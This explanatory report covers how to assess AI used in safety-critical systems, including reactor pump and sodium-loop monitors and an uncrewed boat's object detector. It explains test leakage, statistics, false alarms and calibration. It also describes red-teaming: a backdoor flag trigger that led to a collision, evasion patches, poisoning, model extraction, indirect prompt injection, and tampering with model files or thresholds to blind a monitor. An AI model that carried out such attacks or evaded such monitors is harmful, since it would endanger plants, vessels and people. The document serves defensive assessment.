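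Earlier studies had found that accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60% when researchers kept the parts used for training and testing separate. That drop could have come from training on fewer bearings, so Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test set. Leakage still inflated the scores. They also built an artificial example in which no method could exceed 90.3% accuracy, yet the leaky test produced higher scores. It also made logistic regression appear better than a small decision tree, although the tree did better on unseen bearings once there were at least four to train on. The problem is still common. Of 18 papers from 2025 that the team checked, eight split the data at random, nine split by operating condition, such as load, and one didn't explain its split.

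The pump classifier has a similar weakness. A test run with a 10.0% seal failure differs very little from its neighbours at 9.9% and 10.1%, and the simulator adds no random noise. With 80% of runs in the training set, the chance that both neighbours are outside it is about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The 300 test runs therefore mostly show whether the classifier can interpolate between severities it has seen. The 27 one-hour runs are a slightly better test because the fault starts later, but they begin from the same simulator state and use only severities from the training grid. An assessor could ask for a harder test that excludes a whole band of severities from training, say from 10% to 20%, or starts runs at a different power.

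Sensor data can also leak through overlapping windows. Consecutive windows of L readings that start s readings apart share a fraction (L − s)/L of their contents. The pump detector's windows move forward one second at a time, so two consecutive 20-second windows share 95%. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) reports overlap as high as 99.86%. When the step was increased from 2 readings to 100, precision under a random split fell by a median of 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because there were fewer windows to train on. The paper's rule is to report the overlap next to any score from a random split and treat the score as an upper bound.

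It is better to split the data before making any windows. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes cutting a recording into long blocks and assigning each whole block to training, validation or testing. But blocks from the same pump can still end up in both training and testing. If the applicant wants to use the monitor on pumps it was not trained on, the assessor should keep all the data from some pumps out of training, as Vieira and colleagues do with bearings.

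### How much 27 successes prove

If the sodium monitor caught all of 100 independent test faults, an assessor could put its miss rate below about 3%. To claim with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 1%, the assessor needs a number of independent trials, n, so large that a detector with a 1% miss rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

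The assessor therefore needs 299 trials without a miss. If the detector misses one, 473 trials are needed in total. For the pump study's 27 trials, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.05^(1/27) ≈ 0.105, so a perfect score shows only, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 10.5%.

A detector that meets the requirement can still easily fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would complete 299 trials without a miss only about 22% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, an applicant needs either a much better detector or a longer test that allows a few misses.

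The bound is weaker still for any one type of fault. Smith and colleagues ask assessors to report results separately for important or poorly represented subgroups, but the pump study has only four or five runs for each of its six faults. Catching four faults out of four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. Averages can also hide poor performance on a subgroup. When Vieira and colleagues set one of their models to catch 90% of each type of bearing fault, its false alarm rate was between 6.5% and 9.1% for three types, but 46.3% for damage to the cage, which holds the balls apart. The leaking heat exchanger is the extreme case for the pump monitor. If one fault in seven were a leak like that, the monitor would miss at least 14% of all faults, even if it caught all the others.

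The calculation requires independent and representative trials, which are hard to get for reactor pumps. A plant with about one real fault a year would need about 299 years to collect them. Thirty similar plants could collect them in about ten years, but their pumps, sensors and maintenance would differ, and they would probably replace some of the equipment during that time.

A simulator can produce 299 faults in an afternoon, but someone has to choose them. A test full of 50% seal failures will give a better score than one full of 0.1% failures, and nobody knows how often each occurs in practice. Villarreal and colleagues also introduced every fault instantaneously, and they note that a slowly developing fault might look different. The resulting miss rate applies to the simulated faults, on the simulated plant, in the proportions the tester happened to choose. (If an attacker chooses them,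 the average means even less, which is a matter for the model-vulnerability assessment.)

Correlation reduces the amount of evidence without reducing the number of trials. One of Vieira and colleagues' test sets had up to 240 segments, but these came from only 24 recordings, and many segments from the same recording got nearly the same score. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If trials come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, then n trials are worth about

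n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 300 trials in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.9, this comes to 33. The assessor who thought the miss rate was below 1% can then say only that it is below about 9%.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Villarreal and colleagues first set the alarm threshold at the largest reconstruction error in the training data, but normal operation could trigger the alarm, so they doubled the threshold. The average error in normal operation was 0.618, with a standard deviation of 0.061, which puts the new threshold at 1.24 or higher, at least ten standard deviations above the average. That should prevent most false alarms, at least on the simulator. But small faults cause small errors, so raising the threshold also means a fault has to be larger to trigger the alarm.

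They describe the change as part of the 27-run test, so they may well have chosen the threshold using the same runs they then scored. An assessor would want a new test with the threshold fixed in advance.

Villarreal and colleagues give no false alarm rate for the final threshold. It matters a great deal, because a monitor makes so many decisions. Suppose it checks the pumps once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of normal minutes:

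60 × 24 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 526 false alarms a year

If the plant has one real fault a year and the monitor detects it, only one alarm in 527 is real, even with 99.9% accuracy on normal data. Operators would soon learn to ignore the monitor. To limit false alarms to one a month, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.0023% per minute.

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, fixes the permitted false alarm rate before looking at any results. With a decision every 30 seconds, a rate of 0.1% gives about three false alarms a day, and 1% gives about 29. Reporting a detector's performance at a fixed false alarm rate is more useful than reporting the area under its ROC curve, which also averages over thresholds that no control room would choose. How many false alarms a plant can accept depends on what its operators must do in response and on the safety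 of the plant as a whole.

The pump study's 27 runs include 510 minutes of normal operation before the faults begin, which provide some evidence about false alarms. If the detector raised no alarms in that time and the minutes were independent, the false alarm rate would be below about 0.59% per minute with 95% confidence. That still allows about 3,100 false alarms a year. But the minutes are not independent. Every run starts from the same state of a simulator without random noise, so the normal stretches may be nearly identical.

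Villarreal and colleagues calculate the detection time as the absolute difference between when the fault began and when the detector flagged it. An alarm 40 seconds too early would therefore look the same in their results as one 40 seconds late, so we can't be certain that the detector stayed silent before the fault began.

In a real plant, false alarms tend to come in bursts. A single odd event can put hundreds of consecutive windows over the threshold, so 526 minutes of false alarms might mean 526 separate interruptions or a few long ones. The assessor should count both the windows and the separate episodes. To show that the monitor raises less than one false alarm a month, the assessor would need about three months of normal operation without a false alarm.

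The pump study also didn't test faulty instruments, which may cause many of the alarms in service. In the NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), a speaker from Curtiss-Wright, which sells monitoring software to power plants, said that bad or unreliable instruments account for most of its alarms. The pump study's six faults are all in the pump, and the sensors always work. If a pressure sensor broke, the classifier would report a pump fault, because it has to choose one of the six.

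### From the simulator to a plant

Villarreal and colleagues say they don't know how their models would perform on real data. Blakely's experiment suggests that their performance could drop sharply. He tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical plant and on recordings from a real sodium loop, using the same method to add disturbances to both. The disturbances imitate attacks, but several, such as a drifting sensor, closely resemble faults.

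Two neural detectors closely related to the pump detector, an autoencoder and a network that forecasts the next readings, were tested on a simulator and a real loop. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the better of the two flagged all the disturbed readings from a drifting sensor on the simulator, but only 10% on the real loop. For an unstable control loop, the share fell from 90% to 1%. These are shares of individual readings, so a low figure doesn't mean that the disturbance passed unnoticed. The performance of older statistical methods dropped less on the real loop. Of the seven disturbances common to both, the best of these methods flagged every disturbed reading in six on the simulator and in five on the real loop.

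As Blakely acknowledges, the experiment can't show that simulation caused the drop, because the two plants also differ in other ways. It does support the conclusion that an assessor can't assume that a detection rate measured at one plant will hold at another. The ranking of the detectors carried over somewhat better, though about 22% of pairs changed order. A simulator may therefore help an applicant choose between designs even if it can't show how well the chosen one will work.

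One likely reason for such gaps is that simulated data are too clean. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) calls data from the chemical simulator Blakely used "considerably better behaved" than real process data. Villarreal and colleagues expect plant data to be noisy and unevenly timed, and suggest retuning their models on real records.

Such records exist only in limited amounts. Idaho National Laboratory has more than 1,000 sensor-hours of plant data for testing its own algorithms, according to the NRC summary. For a monitor that reads seven sensors, 1,000 sensor-hours is about six days. That is enough to identify a detector that constantly raises false alarms, but it probably wouldn't include a failing pump.

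### Calibration, drift and retraining

The classifier gives each of the six faults a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. They are useful to an operator only if they are calibrated, which means that diagnoses with 90% confidence turn out to be right about 90% of the time. To check this, an assessor sorts the diagnoses into groups by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were correct. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

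ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of diagnoses in group b and N is the total. In an invented example, 80 diagnoses have an average confidence of 95% and 76 of them are right, while another 20 have an average confidence of 90% and only 12 are right. The first group is perfectly calibrated and the second is 30 points too confident, so the overall error is only 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, even though an operator who acts on a diagnosis from the second group will be wrong 40% of the time. The assessor should therefore report the results for each group as well as the overall error.

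Villarreal and colleagues use only the most probable label and don't report calibration. Their 27 correct answers couldn't show whether the classifier is well calibrated, since one that is right 90% of the time would get all 27 right in about 6% of such tests. The probabilities also cover only the six known faults. When something else goes wrong, the classifier still has to divide 100% among those six, and Smith and colleagues warn that models can be wrong and extremely confident. An assessor should therefore also test the classifier on faults it doesn't know and check whether its confidence falls.

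Even a well-calibrated model can become unreliable when its data change. Smith and colleagues ask for regular comparisons between the data a system receives and its training data, along with a plan for updating the model. For the pump monitor, the simplest comparison is of reactor power, which averaged 98.8% in the training data, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Near the end of a fuel cycle, power may fall gradually during a period called coastdown. At 90% power, the reading would be more than 17 standard deviations below the training average even though nothing is wrong. Farber, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2023), who develop detectors at Idaho National Laboratory, warn that models trained mostly on full-power data may raise false alarms when power drops.

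Drift is hard to handle because a fault detector and a drift check both flag data that differ from the past, so neither can distinguish by itself between a new operating state and a worn pump. If the applicant retrains the detector on recent data, it may learn to treat the worn pump as normal. The applicant should inspect the pump before using those data, and test every updated model on an archive of old faults before it goes into service.

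Independent retraining shows whether a result depends on luck. Training a neural network usually involves random choices, such as its starting values, so two runs on the same data can produce different detectors. Blakely trained each of his 11 detectors with five different random seeds. Six gave the same area under the ROC curve every time, to four decimal places. The autoencoder's score on the real loop varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.039 on average and 0.125 in the worst case, enough to make a mediocre detector look good. An assessor who repeats the training will find out whether the applicant submitted the best of several attempts.

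Retraining can also resolve contradictions in the documentation. Villarreal and colleagues give the size of the classifier's training set as 2,400 runs in one place and 2,700 in another. The larger figure may include the 300 validation runs. An assessor with the code and data could determine the correct figure in a few minutes.

### When the output is text

The pump monitor gives one of a few possible answers, and the tester knows which is correct because the tester caused the fault. A language model that summarises maintenance records or explains a diagnosis can word a correct answer in many ways, or get one sentence wrong in an otherwise correct answer, so the assessor has to decide what an error is before counting errors.

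Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) at Idaho National Laboratory adapted a framework for testing control rooms to help developers choose suitable tests for language models. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* divides a model's life into four phases (data, development, deployment and monitoring) and lists three types of evaluation for each. Verification checks whether the developers built the system correctly, validation checks whether it works as intended, and benchmarking compares it with other models or earlier versions. Each type has an automated and a human form, which makes 24 kinds of evaluation. A developer can use all 24 for a safety-critical system or a selection for a minor update.

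An assessor could apply the same grid to the language model that explains the sodium monitor's diagnoses. A program could do the automated verification at deployment by checking that each explanation names the same component as the physics calculation. Technicians could do the human validation by reading the explanations and saying which part they would replace. The two tests can give different results. An explanation that doesn't name the right thermocouple until the fourth paragraph would pass the program's check but might fail the technicians' test.

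Boring and colleagues found a similar disagreement with MIRACLE, a small language model for finding and summarising documents in the NRC's public archive. Developers compared two versions, one in which nuclear training had replaced general knowledge and one that kept its general knowledge and added the nuclear material. Automated scores and human judgments didn't always agree. Boring and colleagues mention this only briefly and give no figures, so the size of the disagreement isn't clear. Still, it is a good reason not to substitute automated scores for tests with users.

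They recommend human evaluation when no objective measure of correctness exists, when an error could affect safety, and when a model might hide its ignorance behind a plausible answer. But experts also overlook errors. If a reviewer notices only four out of five wrong answers, the assessor needs 373 answers in which the reviewer finds no error, instead of 299, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong. The answers also have to be to different questions, because 373 rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial.

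Leakage also becomes harder to check. The NRC's archive is public, so a general-purpose model may have been trained on the documents, and perhaps on published discussions of them, before anyone wrote the test. The assessor usually can't inspect all of the model's training data. Questions about documents written after its training ended would avoid most of the problem, but they would test only the newest part of the archive.

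GAINE doesn't specify which metrics to use or what score is good enough, and Boring and colleagues leave specific measures to future guidance. For now, an assessor can use GAINE to notice that a type of test is missing, but has to design the test and defend the pass mark without it.

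## Model-vulnerability assessment: red-teaming AI in maritime autonomous systems

None of the tests in the pump study involved an attacker. Three months after the Sandia article, *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) set out RED-AI, a method for model-vulnerability assessment, and reported a trial on an uncrewed boat.

### A boat that has to look out for itself

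The Bauza is an experimental Royal Navy vessel operated by the University of Plymouth. Operators ashore control it by satellite, but the connection can fail for long periods. The boat then has to drift or carry on with nobody watching for other ships. The team tested the dropout protection module, software that takes over when the connection fails. Its object detector, a neural network, finds and labels objects in the picture from the front camera and gives each a confidence score. If the detector finds any object, the boat stops until the operators regain contact; otherwise, it continues its mission.

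The module can therefore fail in two main ways. If it misses a ship, the boat may hit that ship. If it reports an object that isn't there, the boat stops unnecessarily, which an attacker might also find useful. Confusing one kind of ship with another hardly matters, because the boat responds to every object in the same way.

Running a sabotaged model on a large boat in a busy port would have been dangerous, so for the riskier tests the team put the same model on a much smaller boat, Yellow Tin, and kept manual control of the throttle.

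### Five stages and a checklist

RED-AI has five stages, each with a list of questions and tasks that the assessor adapts to the system.

| Stage | Examples from the checklist |
|---|---|
| Define the scope | Decide whether to test the deployed system, a copy or a simulator; agree whom to call if something goes wrong and how to disclose weaknesses |
| Gather information and model the threat | Find out who trained the model and on what data, who can see its outputs, which sensors and defences it has, and whether the owner keeps a record of the AI it uses |
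| Evaluate | Try each relevant class of attack, with and without inside knowledge; test the response to false or failed sensors; rank scenarios by likelihood and by the attacker's gain |
| Report and mitigate | Describe the weaknesses, their possible effects, the fixes and the limits of those fixes; list anything the team couldn't fully evaluate |
| Validate and retest | Check that the fixes work; repeat the tests periodically as new attacks appear |

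Much of this resembles Sandia's eight stages, though RED-AI has no full performance assessment and makes retesting a separate stage. The checklist helps an assessor avoid missing a topic, but it doesn't specify how much effort each test requires. An assessor could tick "Test and collect results from evasion attacks" after an afternoon's work or after three months, and the completed list would look the same.

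Walter and colleagues leave the reporting and retesting stages out of their published account, so readers can't tell whether any fix worked on the Bauza.

### The classes of attack

Red teams have used different names for the same attacks. Smith and colleagues divide them into evasion, subversion, stealing and misuse, while RED-AI uses evasion, poisoning, extraction and inversion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common vocabulary, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The current edition (NIST, 2025) uses "poisoning" for what Smith and colleagues call subversion, and classes the theft of a model or its data as a privacy attack. The table below uses the NIST terms. The harms are invented examples, and the last column suggests what an assessor could request.

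| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Possible harm to a safety function | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: altering an input so that a finished model gets it wrong | Control over what a sensor records, or over the data on its way to the model | A boat fails to detect a ship ahead | Results of attacks designed for this model and its defences, some of them with real sensors |
| Poisoning: corrupting what a model learns | Control over some of the training data, the labels, the training code or the model | A fault detector learns to accept a dangerous reading as normal | The origin of all data and ready-made models, access logs, and a comparison with a model trained on trusted data |
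| Model extraction: working out a model's design or copying its behaviour | Usually the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs | An attacker practises on a copy before attacking the real system | A list of who can see the outputs and in how much detail, with query limits and logs |
| Data extraction: learning about the training data | The ability to query the model, or a copy of the model itself | A diagnostic model reveals that a patient was in a study of a rare disease | A list of sensitive data and the results of attempts to recover them |
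| Misuse: getting a generative model to produce what its developers tried to block | The ability to send it text or other inputs | A plant assistant explains how to bypass a safety interlock | A list of restricted outputs and the results of attempts to obtain them |

NIST also classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most query the model and see its answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between.

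Attackers can fool a classifier without knowing its internals, and recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who can't query the model can prepare an attack on a similar one, and it may well work on the real model because different models often make similar mistakes. Extracting a copy of the model can therefore matter for a safety system even when the model has no commercial value and contains no private data.

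Poisoning deserves particular attention in industrial plants because owners often retrain detectors on recent operating data to keep up with gradual changes in the plant. According to NIST, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the owner collects this data, so that the detector later classifies a real attack as normal. An assessor should therefore ask who inspects new data before each retraining, and whether the archive of old faults used to test updated models also includes attacks.

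"Misuse" has changed its meaning somewhat. Smith and colleagues give the example of faked audio and video, while NIST uses the term for getting around the restrictions on a generative model. The Bauza's detector has no restricted outputs, so an assessor can rule out this kind of misuse in a sentence, but can't do so as easily for the language model that explains the sodium monitor's diagnoses. That model may also be open to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads, such as a maintenance record. Language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, and NIST reports that current defences don't fully prevent such attacks. The assessor should find out what the model could do if it followed a hidden instruction, and whether it needs those powers.

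### What the team found on the Bauza

The clearest result came from a backdoor, a form of poisoning in which a model behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger pattern. Walter and colleagues altered the stored training data, trained the detector on them and ran it on a boat at sea. The detector recognised another vessel as usual, but stopped recognising it when it displayed the trigger, a multicoloured flag, and the boat ran into the vessel. The team had also altered the validation data, so the problem did not show in the model's scores.

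This attack requires access to the developers' data. The team found little logging and no policy on such attacks, and most of the antivirus products they tried didn't flag the program that altered the data. A clean antivirus scan is therefore poor evidence that nobody has tampered with a training set.

The evidence on evasion is more mixed. Small changes to a digital image reduced the detector's confidence in a boat from 0.82 to below 0.3, the threshold for reporting an object. To do this at sea, an attacker would have to alter the camera feed as it arrives, at 60 frames a second. Walter and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with that much access could probably take over the autonomous boat by simpler means.

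They considered an adversarial patch, a pattern placed in view of the camera, one of the most likely attacks because it requires no access to the boat. But they added their patch to a digital image and didn't test it on a real vessel. Even before the patch was added, the detector recognized the vessel with a confidence of only 0.57, in rain and difficult light.

The red team didn't test model-stealing attacks. It judged them unlikely because few people can see the model's outputs and someone who wanted a similar model could easily build one.

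The published account doesn't give the number of attempts or the success rate for any attack. A single collision is enough to show that the owner has a problem to fix, but a regulator couldn't use it to estimate how often the attack would work. The team was also not very independent, since the university operates the boat and Barrett wrote the study that describes the module's design.

### What the owner could do

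Many of the recommended fixes are ordinary good practice:

- To prevent poisoning, the owner can restrict and log access to the training data, store digital fingerprints (hashes) that reveal any change, and protect the cloud account used for training.
- To make evasion harder, the owner can secure the boat during transport and storage, filter images before the detector receives them, train the detector on attacked images, and add other types of sensor.
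- To limit stealing, the owner can show the outputs only to operators and hide or round the confidence scores.

The module was also missing from the marine station's software records, so staff might not have known to update it. Adding it to the records would cost almost nothing.

Walter and colleagues built a neural network to find poisoned images, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.71. On a dataset with the same mix as theirs and 100 poisoned images, it would flag about 81 images, 71 of them poisoned, and miss the other 29. That makes it useful for screening, but earlier research they cite suggests that an attacker may need to poison less than 0.1% of a dataset, and they don't report whether the images their network missed would be enough to create a backdoor.

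### Why random tests can't limit the risk

The pump monitor's 299 trials without a miss put its miss rate below 1% only if the test faults are a random sample of those that will occur in service, so the calculation doesn't hold when an attacker chooses the faults.

Suppose a detector receives an ordinary input x, and an attacker can add any change δ from a permitted set. Random testing estimates

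P(the detector fails on x)

but the owner also needs to know

P(the detector fails on x + δ for at least one permitted δ)

A system can fail on 0.1% of random inputs but on 100% of the inputs an attacker chooses. If one input in a million causes a failure, 299 random tests have about a 0.03% chance of including such an input. An attacker who can search for that input, or who created it by poisoning the training data, doesn't depend on chance to find it.

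Backdoors are the extreme case, because a poisoned model can pass any number of tests that don't include the trigger. A ten-by-ten grid of black and white squares allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰, and a trigger doesn't have to be a grid. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, concludes that testing every possible trigger is intractable. It recommends making such attacks hard to carry out and, where an attack would degrade performance, using a separate monitor to watch the model in use. Testers can then simulate a backdoor and check whether the monitor detects the problem. On the Bauza, for example, a radar alarm that doesn't depend on the camera could serve as the monitor.

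Statistics can still estimate how often a particular attack succeeds. Suppose a red team fixes the design of a patch and tries it on 20 approaches in randomly chosen light and sea conditions, and the patch hides the vessel in 18 of them. The 95% confidence interval for this patch's success rate is about 68% to 99%, but that doesn't limit how often a better patch would succeed.

### What makes a finding meaningful

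A useful red-teaming finding states who could carry out the attack, whether it works in the physical world, and what resources it requires. Reporting only that a model is vulnerable to evasion gives a regulator little to act on, because this is true of almost any neural network. For the Bauza, a useful finding might read: "Someone with no access to the boat can prevent it from detecting another vessel in 18 of 20 daylight approaches by hanging a two-metre banner on that vessel."

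Red teams at industrial plants usually have to construct attacks themselves. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), which concerns false sensor data in nuclear reactors, explains that realistic examples are extremely hard to collect because such attacks are rare and can take many forms.

Blakely provides one of the more careful threat models in his comparison of a simulator and a real sodium loop. He derived nine kinds of disturbance from an analysis of how control of the sodium facility could fail, and defined four tiers of severity:

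| Tier | What the attacker knows | How far the attacker goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The range of past readings | Stays where normal operation usually is |
| 2 | How the plant's physics connects its sensors | Goes beyond usual readings but stays within the permitted range |
| 3 | The same physics | Pushes readings towards the limits |
| 4 | Nothing | Ignores the limits |

Blakely concentrates on the second tier. An ordinary alarm that sounds when a reading leaves its permitted range can catch some disturbances in the top two tiers but none in the second, so the owner has more reason to want a learned detector there. Comparing an AI model with the cheapest existing safeguard is a good habit for any assessor.

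The permitted range is part of the attack budget, which limits what the attacker can change, by how much, and with how many attempts. The range has to suit each sensor. In Blakely's simulator, the fastest permitted rate of change for one sensor was 5,201 times that for another, in different units, so a single limit for all sensors would have made no sense. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) uses another kind of budget. The attacker knows everything about the neural network that protects the grid, which is the worst case, but can alter only the sensors already within reach.

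Blakely points out that staying within his limits doesn't prove that an attacker could produce those readings in a real plant, or that the readings would do any damage. In the sea trials, the sun's position affected how reliably the trigger worked, and salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened both the attack and normal detection. A published single-pixel attack worked less well on the Bauza's high-resolution images than on the small images in the original research.

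### When an attack fails

A red team may fail to hide a ship from the detector because the model is robust, but also because the team ran out of time, chose the wrong method or set too tight a limit on changes to the image. Walter and colleagues had limited success when they allowed themselves to change only 50 pixels, but a less restricted attack hid the boat from the detector. An assessor who had seen only the 50-pixel test might have wrongly concluded that the model was robust.

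NIST describes how researchers bypassed ten published methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and how others broke 13 defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Some defences had appeared to work because they hid the information that standard attacks rely on, without fixing the model's underlying errors. Passing a test with well-known attacks may therefore show only that the designers prepared for those attacks.

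Blakely's detection rates are probably also higher than they would be against a determined attacker. His program draws the size of each disturbance at random from the range for its tier, whereas a real attacker would choose the size. He didn't test an attacker who queries the detector or looks for the most harmful change it will miss.

An assessor can make a failed attack more informative by recording how long the team spent, what it knew about the defences and whether it adapted its attacks to them. The team should also run the same attack with the defence switched off. If the attack still fails, the test provides no evidence about the defence. Even then, the assessor should report that the team found no successful attack within a stated budget, not that the model is secure. NIST still considers such testing worthwhile because it can eliminate the easier attacks, leaving only those that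 require more skill or patience than most attackers have.

### How well defences work

NIST identifies three defences against evasion that have held up better than others. Adversarial training adds attacked examples with the correct labels to the training data. Randomized smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes the most frequent answer. Formal verification proves mathematically that no change to the input within given limits can alter the output.

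Unlike random testing, smoothing and verification can provide a guarantee that holds even when an attacker chooses the input. But the guarantee covers only changes up to a certain size, and with smoothing it usually applies to only some of the inputs. A patch changes a small part of the image by a large amount, so it would probably fall outside a guarantee designed for faint changes across the whole image. Verification also requires a great deal of computation for large networks.

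Adversarial training and smoothing usually reduce accuracy on normal data. If an owner adds them after the performance assessment, the changed model may miss more ships in ordinary weather, and the performance specialists have to repeat their tests. This is a good reason to run the two assessments together. Poisoning is even harder to defend against. NIST reports that data screening works less well when the attacker alters only a small share of the data, and that some backdoors survive later retraining.

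Walter and colleagues recommended adding more sensors to the Bauza and later tested the idea at sea. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) combine several sources, such as cameras, radar and the identification signals that ships broadcast. A patch that fools a camera has no direct effect on radar. They report that the combined system reduced loss, a numerical measure of error, by up to 100% for successful patch attacks and for false signals, and by up to 35% for attacks that altered several inputs at once. These are best cases, so an owner may see smaller reductions.

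The three researchers also tested the combined system with RED-AI and found that a basic version could still be fooled. An attacker could coordinate false identification signals with a small real object, such as a buoy, that both the radar and the camera would detect. They strengthened the design in response. Because they wrote the test method, built the defence and evaluated it themselves, an outside team might well find weaknesses they missed.

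NIST warns that combining types of data doesn't automatically make a model more robust, and that researchers have attacked several types at once. For a system with several sensors, an assessor should request a coordinated attack on all of them. The assessor should also ask what happens when an attacker disables all but one sensor, because the system may then rely entirely on the one that remains.

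### Would an attacker bother?

An attacker who can steal a password may not need a clever attack on a neural network. The National Academies write that traditional cyber threats "frequently dominate" the new ones, and that attacks requiring unrestricted access to a model are unlikely to be practical against a well-protected military system. Criminals also seem to prefer simple methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 as attempts to fool the detector, and these relied on tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of mathematical optimisation.

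The objection is strong for attacks like the altered camera feed, but it doesn't apply to every attack on a model. An attacker can hang a banner on a boat without breaking into any system. The National Academies make the same point about camouflage and other physical deception, and add that an attacker can prepare an attack on a more accessible model and then use it on the protected one. Good network security also won't remove a backdoor that arrived in an external dataset or ready-made model. The criminals who blurred their web pages were still attacking a model, but with a simple method, so a red team should try simple methods before it spends weeks on sophisticated ones.

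The weight of the objection depends on the system. The Bauza's camera faces a public waterway, where anyone can put something in front of it, so evasion by outsiders should be a high priority for the assessor. The sodium monitor reads thermocouples inside a guarded building, and someone who can alter their signals probably already has access to the plant or its network. For the monitor, an assessor with limited time would do better to examine where the calibration data came from and who can change them, and leave most of the remaining effort to the cybersecurity specialists.

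## Cybersecurity assessment: the software and data around the model

A temperature reading from the sodium loop passes through several programs and files before it becomes a diagnosis on the operator's screen, and an intruder could interfere at any of them. Smith and colleagues have assessors trace this path, test each transfer for weaknesses, and check how a change there affects the model's output.

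### From the thermocouple to the screen

The table follows the sodium monitor's data from start to finish. Some details, such as which settings are stored in editable files, are assumptions that an assessor would have to confirm.

| Interface | What the assessor checks | What tampering could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Who can reach the wiring and signal converters; whether the controller and the data store receive the same value | Change how the plant runs as well as what the monitor reports |
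| Data store | Which accounts and programs can write to it; whether it logs changes to old records | Make the monitor diagnose a plant that doesn't exist |
| Preprocessing | Whether the running code matches the reviewed code; how it treats missing or extreme values | Smooth away a real disturbance |
| Model file | Who can replace it; whether the monitor verifies its origin before loading it | Blind the monitor to one kind of fault, or run the intruder's own commands |
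| Settings | Where the thresholds and prior probabilities are; who approves a change | Delay an alarm or blame the wrong part |
| Update data | Who selects the records for recalibration; whether anyone compares them with a separate instrument | Teach the monitor that a fault is normal |
| Display | Whether the screen agrees with the monitor's own log; how it marks old results | Show "no fault" after the monitor has raised an alarm |

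How far a false reading spreads depends on where the intruder inserts it. The cold trap's fan controller uses the lowest of 24 thermocouple readings. In an invented example, the coldest thermocouple reads 150 °C and an intruder makes another read 130 °C. If the controller receives the false value, it will treat the trap as 20 °C colder than it is and slow the fan. The trap then warms up, and more impurities stay dissolved in the sodium. One false sensor is enough to cause this, but overcooling the trap is harder because if the intruder raises the lowest reading, the controller uses the next lowest.

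If the intruder makes the same change in the data store, the fan should keep running as before and only the monitor gets false data. This is true only if the controller reads the sensors directly, which the assessor should check at the plant and not just on the network diagram.

Someone can hide a disturbance without touching the model by lengthening the averaging period in preprocessing. A 30-degree disturbance that lasts ten seconds adds 10 degrees to a 30-second average, but only half a degree to a ten-minute average. A reviewer might well mistake the change for routine maintenance to reduce noise.

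Many systems load a saved model instead of retraining it each time, so an intruder can replace the whole file or, as Smith and colleagues add, change part of it. For the sodium monitor, the file would hold the fitted values of the physics model. An intruder could widen the uncertainty band for only one thermocouple, and the monitor would still pass a short acceptance test on other faults. Some neural network file formats can also contain instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file, so a replaced model can give the intruder control of the machine.

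The usual protection is a hash, or digital fingerprint. A hash stored in the same folder as the file is of little use, because whoever replaces the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature is better if the signing key is stored elsewhere, but an intruder could still reinstall an old version that has a known weakness and a valid signature. The assessor should try an altered file, an altered file with a matching hash, and an outdated file with a valid signature.

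Settings are even easier to change. With an alarm threshold of 4 °C, the monitor would detect the 5 °C bias that Blakely and colleagues added to thermocouple 117. Changing one character in the configuration file would raise the threshold to 6 °C, and the monitor would no longer detect the bias. Settings may also be in environment variables, values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts, so an assessor who checks only files could miss them. Smith and colleagues mention another target, the threshold that determines when a model retrains. An intruder who has already altered the stored data could change this threshold so that the model retrains on the altered data sooner.

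An intruder who tampers with update data has to work slowly to avoid detection. Suppose the owner recalibrates the monitor every month, and the intruder raises one stored temperature by a further 0.2 °C each time. After 25 months the reading is 5 °C too high, although the tampering never added more than 0.2 °C at once. The conservation equations limit this attack because the energy flows still have to balance, but recalibration can absorb a small error into an estimate such as the heat loss from a pipe. A technician with a separate thermometer would find the error in minutes, so assessors have reason to ask when someone last took such a measurement.

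The display can mislead the operator even when the monitor has worked correctly. If the screen fetches results from storage, an intruder can change them there or block new ones, leaving an old "no fault" result on the screen. An intruder can also attack through the language model that explains the diagnosis. The operator should be able to see the component identified by the physics calculation next to the explanation, and the assessor should check what happens when the two disagree.

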